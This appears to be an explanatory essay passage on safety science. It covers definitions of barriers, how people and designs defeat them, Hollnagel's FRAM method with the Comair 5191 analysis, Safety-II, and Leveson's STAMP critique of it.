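Sklet's list of performance measures also includes response time, which Hollnagel's 1995 list leaves out. Hollnagel's "delay" is the time it takes to introduce a barrier. Even strong gates are useless if they take 30 seconds to close and the train arrives 25 seconds after the sensor detects it. Sklet also separates reliability from effectiveness. A shutdown valve that closes every time but leaks inside is reliable but not fully effective.

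### Is almost everything a barrier?

Critics object that such broad definitions allow almost anything to count as a barrier. If a rule is a barrier, then the training course that teaches it, the manager who pays for the course and the company's attitude to safety might be barriers too.

According to Sklet, a barrier function must have a direct and significant effect on an accident or its consequences. Anything with only an indirect effect is a "risk influencing factor". A gas detector can be part of a barrier, but testing the detector is a risk influencing factor, and so is the competence of the person who checks someone else's work.

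This removes the manager and the company's attitude from the list, but it is hard to apply consistently. Sklet counts inspecting a pipe for corrosion as a barrier, even though inspection, like testing a gas detector, only reveals a fault that someone then has to fix.

Other writers prefer a narrower meaning. Petersen would use "barrier" only for material objects and argues that applying it to training or procedures misuses a metaphor, because it encourages people to think of a procedure as a wall. Petersen quotes the safety researcher Andrew Hale and colleagues, who see rules only as elements of a barrier, "since on their own they achieve nothing". Kjellén (2023), in *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers*, also uses the older meaning, in which a barrier intervenes in a flow of energy. Kjellén needed checklists that inspectors could use on building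 sites, and says that this meaning makes it easier to decide where a barrier begins and ends.

In *Building barriers*, Woodier and Weaver, who both worked for England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, show how the broad meaning of "barrier" can mislead hospitals. The health service describes certain incidents as wholly preventable because strong barriers exist against them. One such barrier is a lock that stops a window from opening far enough for a patient to fall out. But for some other incidents, such as operating on the wrong patient, the supposed barrier is a checklist, which works only if a busy team uses it properly. Woodier and Weaver call the checklist a "safeguard", because a hospital that counts it as a barrier may wrongly believe the problem is solved.

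Their concern is justified, but Hollnagel's classification partly addresses it, because calling a checklist a symbolic barrier implies that people can ignore it. The problem arises when someone leaves out the word "symbolic" and reports to the board that the hospital has five barriers against wrong-site surgery.

### How people and designs defeat barriers

Busby and Hughes examined 50 drilling accidents and identified 116 barriers that had failed or were missing. Of these, 50 were physical, 45 organisational and 21 human. The reports cover only accidents, and nobody counted the barriers that worked when there was no accident, so these figures don't show that physical barriers are the least reliable.

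Many of the failures involved a mismatch between the design and the work. On one rig, designers had mounted exposed power cables well above the equipment, but the space was so cramped that operators had to turn the equipment on end to move it, and then it reached the cables. At another site, someone had removed the protective hoops from parts of a ladder because they were in the way.

In other cases the barrier led to the behaviour that defeated it. One designer made a heavy watertight door close slowly, so that anyone in the doorway would have time to get clear. It also opened slowly, so people in a hurry opened it only partway. The door then had less distance to close, which removed the extra time, and it crushed an operator.

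Another designer added an automatic cut-off in case an operator forgot to stop filling a tank. An operator saw the device and reasoned that it was now safe to walk away. Suppose operators forget once in 100 fillings and the cut-off independently fails once in 100. The tank then overflows once in 10,000 fillings if operators still try to stop the filling themselves, but once in 100 if they leave the job to the cut-off.

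Busby and Hughes argue that the designer and the operator both understood how the cut-off worked but disagreed about what it was for. The designer meant it as a backup, while the operator saw it as a chance to do something else. Designers may not learn of such misunderstandings, because people reading about an accident tend to blame the operator's foolishness. Busby and Hughes therefore built a tool that shows designers how similar barriers have failed. It gives no probabilities, and engineers who tried it doubted that drilling data would transfer to other industries.

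Barriers that cause their own failure seem to be uncommon. Busby, Chung and Wen (2004), in *A situational analysis of how barriers to systemic failure are undermined*, also studied 50 drilling reports and found this in only a few cases. But the cut-off is a functional barrier, which in principle doesn't depend on anyone's understanding. In practice, people change how they work once a barrier is there, so the designer has to consider how they will interpret an interlock as well as a sign.

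Extra barriers don't help much if they share a weakness, such as dependence on the same power supply or the same person. Rosness and colleagues point out that people maintain and monitor a plant's barriers and can switch them off, so a single mistaken belief about the state of the plant can disable more than one barrier.

### "Risk + barriers = safety?"

Hollnagel later published a paper called *Risk+barriers=safety?* (2008). Adding barriers doesn't guarantee safety, because people have to expect a kind of accident before they can put up a barrier against it. Even a sprinkler, which works whatever started the fire, is installed only because somebody expected a fire.

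In one of Busby and Hughes's cases, a crane had switches that cut the power if the boom moved beyond its safe limits. The boom crept past the limits after the power was off, and the crane toppled. The designer had apparently assumed that the boom would move only under power, so more switches of the same kind would have made no difference. Someone watching the boom could have noticed it creeping, even without having predicted it.

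## From the systemic model to functional resonance and Safety-II, 2004 to 2026

A supervisor watching for trouble needs to know where to look. In the 2004 book, Hollnagel introduced a method for working this out, the Functional Resonance Accident Model (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM describes how work normally gets done, judges how each part varies, and looks for variations that could reinforce one another.

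The term "functional resonance" comes from physics. A child on a swing goes higher if someone pushes in time with the swing. Hollnagel (2008), in *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*, gives the example of London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed severely as people walked across it. One walker would have made no noticeable difference. Hollnagel argues that small variations in many tasks can similarly combine and push one task well outside its normal range.

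The comparison with physical resonance is inexact. Engineers can calculate the frequency at which a bridge will sway, but tasks on a hospital ward have no such frequency, so an analyst has to judge whether variations in those tasks will reinforce one another or cancel out.

### How FRAM works

FRAM starts from four assumptions: success and failure have the same source, people's adjustments to their work are approximate, large effects can emerge from small variations, and variations can resonate.

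Hollnagel and Speziali, citing the 2004 book, list five steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis and describe the situation.
2. Identify the essential functions and describe each by six aspects.
3. Use a checklist to judge how much each function could vary, both normally and at worst.
4. Look for dependencies between functions through which variations could combine.
5. Choose barriers that damp the variability, and specify what to monitor.

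A function is something that people or machines do. The table applies the six aspects to the insulin injection in the invented hospital accident.

| Aspect | Meaning | Injecting insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The prescription |
| Output | The result | A patient who has had the dose |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The other nurse has checked the dose |
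| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Insulin, a syringe and a nurse |
| Time | Limits on when it happens and how long it takes | Before supper |
| Control | What guides or supervises it | The ward's rules |

The analyst finds the links between functions by matching their aspects. For example, the output of "check the dose" is a precondition of "inject the insulin". The functions have no fixed order, so the analyst can easily add one that turns out to be relevant.

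The analyst also has to ask whether people will carry on when something is missing. The procedure calls for a check before insulin is injected, but on the Saturday of the overdose the nurse injected it first to save time. Hollnagel calls this kind of choice an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off.

### Comair flight 5191

*Analysis of Comair flight 5191 with the Functional Resonance Accident Model* (Hollnagel, Pruchnicki and colleagues, 2008) applied FRAM to a real accident. Shortly after 6 a.m. on 27 August 2006, a 50-seat jet tried to take off from Lexington, Kentucky, on runway 26 instead of the longer runway 22. It hit an earth bank and then trees, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the available cues to identify where they were and to check that they were on the correct runway.

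The FRAM analysis begins with the functions in a normal departure, such as reviewing airport data, taxiing and turning onto the runway. Hollnagel and colleagues then look at how each function varied that morning.

The review of the airport data went wrong first. A notice about a taxiway closed for construction was missing from the crew's papers. The control tower should also have included it in a recorded broadcast but didn't, and the investigators never found out why. The closure mattered because it changed the route the pilots were used to.

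The taxi to the runway varied in several ways. The chart labelled one taxiway A4, but the sign beside it was marked A6. The first officer had a longer checklist than usual because this was the first flight of the day, and spent much of the taxi looking down at it. The two pilots chatted for about 40 seconds while the taxiway made several turns. When they stopped at runway 26, the first officer spoke to the passengers over the intercom and couldn't see the runway sign from the right-hand seat. A single controller was doing every job in the tower.

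In the analysis, the missing information affects a precondition of taxiing, the faulty chart is a poor resource, and the conversation weakens control. The aircraft ended up on a runway that was too short, so a precondition of takeoff was not met.

Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that the NTSB fell short by treating the crew's failures as the primary cause. They also object that its recommendations were mostly about following procedures and presenting information better, rather than managing variability.

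The analysis makes the crew's mistake easier to understand, but Hollnagel and colleagues name no particular barrier or indicator that would have helped. One obvious candidate, a routine compass check, doesn't require FRAM. Runway numbers give the compass heading in tens of degrees, so an aircraft lined up on runway 26 points about 40 degrees away from the heading for runway 22. The check would catch the error whatever had led the crew to the wrong runway.

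Two of the four authors worked for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union that had made its own submission to the NTSB. Unions, like owners, have an interest in who gets the blame, but that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

Some of the "variability" also looks like plain failure. Regulations required the tower to broadcast the notice, and it didn't. The same problem arises with Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000 after the threads failed in a nut on the jackscrew that moves the horizontal part of the tail. In his 2008 slides, Hollnagel diagrams the accident as ten linked functions, including certification, lubricating the jackscrew and checking it for wear. *The Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Accident* (Woltjer and Hollnagel, 2007) includes "negligent safety culture" among the things that can resonate with one another. If negligence counts as variability,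 it is harder to maintain that accidents come from normal work.

### From accident model to analysis method

FRAM's full name soon changed to the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. After the book came out, Hollnagel moved to a research centre in the south of France, where people interested in FRAM began to meet informally. A PhD student named the group the FRAMily. According to *Framing the FRAM* (2020), by Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues including Hollnagel, the group's discussions made it clear that FRAM was a method rather than a model, and that it could describe complex work in general.

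Under the new name, an analyst uses the method to produce a model of some particular work, showing all the links that could occur between its functions. For a given accident or future scenario, the analyst marks the links that do occur, and Hollnagel calls this set of links an instantiation. One model of the hospital ward could therefore cover both the overdose and an evening when nothing went wrong.

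Patriarca and colleagues searched for English-language work on FRAM up to August 2019 and ended up with 193 documents. Aviation was by far the most common subject. Thirteen of the 355 authors contributed to more than 40% of the documents, and four of the six reviewers had made substantial use of FRAM in their PhD theses. These figures show that FRAM has an active community, but they don't measure whether it prevents more accidents than other methods.

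### Choosing a method

In 2008, Hollnagel and Speziali considered FRAM as one method among many in a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator. The industry had relied since the 1990s on MTO, an investigation method that gives equal attention to people, technology and organisations, and the regulator wanted to know how it compared with the alternatives. Hollnagel and Speziali listed 21 methods, then dropped those that overlapped or weren't primarily for investigating accidents. They wrote in their summary that seven were left, but they describe nine in the body of the survey.

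They sorted the nine by two properties of the system under investigation, rather than by the book's three types of model. The first was Perrow's coupling. The second, tractability, replaced Perrow's scale from linear to complex and meant how easily someone can describe the system. A post office is tractable because its workings are known, a description needs few details, and it doesn't change before the description is finished. A hospital emergency department is intractable because the work changes too fast for anyone to describe it completely.

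| | Tractable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosely coupled** | Svenson's AEB; HERA, for human error in air traffic control; root cause analysis; HINT, for trends in minor events | None |
| **Tightly coupled** | Swiss cheese; MTO; CREAM, an earlier method of Hollnagel's | STAMP; FRAM |

One cell is empty because systems of that kind, such as universities, have had few notable accidents. Nancy Leveson devised STAMP, a rival systemic method.

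Investigators can place an accident in the table by asking, for example, whether something similar had happened before or whether the consequences were out of proportion to the initiating event. Hollnagel and Speziali conclude that no method is best for all conditions. In a foreword, the regulator adds that methods such as MTO and CREAM suit most incidents in the nuclear industry, and that even simpler methods are enough for many minor events.

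This is sensible advice, and it leaves a legitimate place for root cause analysis, which the book's subtitle seems to rule out. But Hollnagel and Speziali placed the methods by their assumptions, without trying them on the same accidents. They admit that people very rarely investigate an accident in more than one way, and that even then there is no independent standard for judging the findings. Hollnagel had also devised two of the nine methods.

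FRAM also requires extensive experience of both the industry and human factors, because it has no ready-made list of causes to choose from. Using it may be worth the effort after a reactor accident, but probably not after someone slips on a wet floor.

### From accidents to everyday work

Hollnagel later used the name Safety-I for the view that safety means as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II for the view that it means as many things as possible go right.

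Safety-II keeps the book's central idea that performance variability produces both success and failure. Patriarca and colleagues trace this idea to a 1983 paper in which Hollnagel argued that a theory of action must explain mistakes and correct performance by the same mechanisms.

The main object of study shifted from accidents and their prevention in the 2004 book to everyday work in Safety-II. An investigator should first understand how things usually go right, then use that to explain how they went wrong. This approach also provides far more to observe. If a ward gives 10,000 insulin injections for every serious overdose, someone who studies only overdoses may wait years for the next case, while someone who watches ordinary evenings could discover within a week that the second signature usually comes late.

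Safety-II is closely related to resilience engineering, the study of how people and organisations anticipate trouble and adjust to it. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, writes that resilience engineering has become a school of its own. Hollnagel, David Woods and Leveson produced an early book on it in 2006, though Leveson later became one of Hollnagel's most severe critics.

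### Leveson's alternative

Leveson published STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes) in 2004, the same year as Hollnagel's book. Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A system's behaviour must stay within limits, called constraints, and a structure of people and equipment enforces them through instructions and feedback. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, and the analyst's job is to find out why.

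One constraint on the hospital ward is that no patient gets far more insulin than the doctor ordered. A manager helps enforce it by requiring a second check, and gets feedback from the signatures on the charts. But a signature looks the same whether the nurse checked the dose before or after the injection, so the manager sees a full set of signatures and thinks the check is working. A STAMP analyst might recommend a system that records the time of each check and releases the insulin only after the check is done.

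FRAM could lead to the same recommendation, but a FRAM analyst starts with how the nurses do their work, while a STAMP analyst starts with what must never happen and who is supposed to prevent it. In 2008, Hollnagel and Speziali judged that STAMP took considerable effort and was suitable only for experienced users.

### Is FRAM linear?

In her 2020 critique, Leveson classes FRAM with linear chains of events and also argues that it isn't an analysis method. She argues that drawing functions and the links between them produces what engineers call a specification, which they analyse afterwards. FRAM diagrams, in which each function is a hexagon with one corner for each aspect, seem to her almost identical to SADT, a diagramming technique from the 1960s. She had found no way of analysing a finished FRAM diagram, and couldn't imagine how anyone would draw one for an aircraft or a nuclear power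 plant.

Hollnagel has described FRAM as a method without a model. Leveson replies that its four principles are assumptions about how things happen, and that such assumptions are a model. She is right, even by Hollnagel's earlier definition of an accident model as a set of assumptions.

The charge of linearity is weaker. The links in a FRAM diagram can form loops, whereas in a row of dominoes each event happens once, in a fixed order. In one of Hollnagel's 2008 examples, an air traffic controller thinks of a solution to a conflict between aircraft, evaluates it, rejects it and looks for another. Hollnagel also says that resonance can't be reduced to a simple combination of causal links. Leveson relied mainly on his two later books about Safety-II, in which FRAM is not the main subject.

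Still, a FRAM analysis of a particular accident can look quite like a set of causal chains. Every link in the Comair analysis, from the missing notice to the wrong runway, would fit into an ordinary diagram of causes.

Her complaint about analysis is harder to answer. FRAM helps an analyst see where variations could meet, but it has no clear rule for when they will reinforce one another and produce resonance. The original method leaves this to the analyst's judgement. Some users have tried to fill the gap with quantitative versions of the method, which the review by Patriarca and colleagues covers.

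### Is Safety-I a straw man?

Leveson also says that in 40 years of safety engineering she has never come across an industry that works the way Hollnagel describes as Safety-I. He calls Safety-I reactive, but engineers have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen. In a 2026 paper on health care, Leveson points out that hospitals don't wait for a crisis before introducing infection control. She also complains that Hollnagel gives almost no citations to show who holds the beliefs he attacks.

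This charge is convincing when applied to the word "reactive". Hollnagel's definition includes responding to unacceptable risks as well as to accidents, but it is odd to call that reactive, since engineers had been using fault trees and similar methods for decades to find problems in advance.

The charge is less convincing about how people explain accidents. In her 2026 paper, Leveson writes that standard safety engineering attributes hazards to linear chains of failures, and that investigators look for the chain and its root cause. This is close to what Hollnagel said about Safety-I.

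Leveson's objection to the phrase "go right" is also strong. A chemical plant may meet its daily quota, which counts as going right, while releasing more toxic chemicals. She adds that long success can make people overconfident. On the ward, thousands of injections may have caused no harm only because the first nurse usually read the prescription correctly, so they don't show that late checks are safe. Anyone who studies everyday work therefore needs to look for the conditions success depends on, as well as count successes.

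Hollnagel would still try to prevent accidents. Leveson notes with some frustration that he criticises Safety-I at length and then recommends continuing it alongside Safety-II. Hollnagel and Leveson are also closer on human behaviour than their tone suggests. Leveson writes that people "usually vary their performance for very good reasons". She wants to design systems so that this variation isn't dangerous, while Hollnagel puts more emphasis on monitoring and managing it, and a hospital can do both.

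### Influence up to 2026

Hollnagel's ideas have widely influenced patient safety through resilience engineering, the language of Safety-II, FRAM and the communities that formed around them, but it is less clear how far they have changed practice. Leveson writes that neither Safety-I nor Safety-II is in wide use. In *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, a response to a proposal to adopt Safety-II in health care, Lawton (2018) argues that people shouldn't dismiss Safety-I just because the measures taken in its name don't always live up to its original "systems thinking". On this view, a hospital that blames a nurse and orders retraining has applied Safety-I badly.

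FRAM is also still used for its original purpose, analysing accidents. *FRAM Analysis of a Berthing Accident in a High-Throughput Brazilian Port* (França, Neves and colleagues, 2026) uses it to re-examine a ship accident. *Safety Science* has devoted a special issue to Hollnagel, in which Woltjer applies several of Hollnagel's models to long-standing problems with cockpit automation. Hollnagel gave a keynote at Lund in June 2026, and his recent book is titled *From Safety to Safely*.

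Some FRAM users have begun to write about AI. They argue that fault trees require a detailed diagram of how a system works, which is almost impossible to draw for software that teams have built up layer by layer. They add that opaque AI components make it even harder. This work draws mainly on Hollnagel, although one proposal would combine FRAM with Leveson's STAMP and fault trees.
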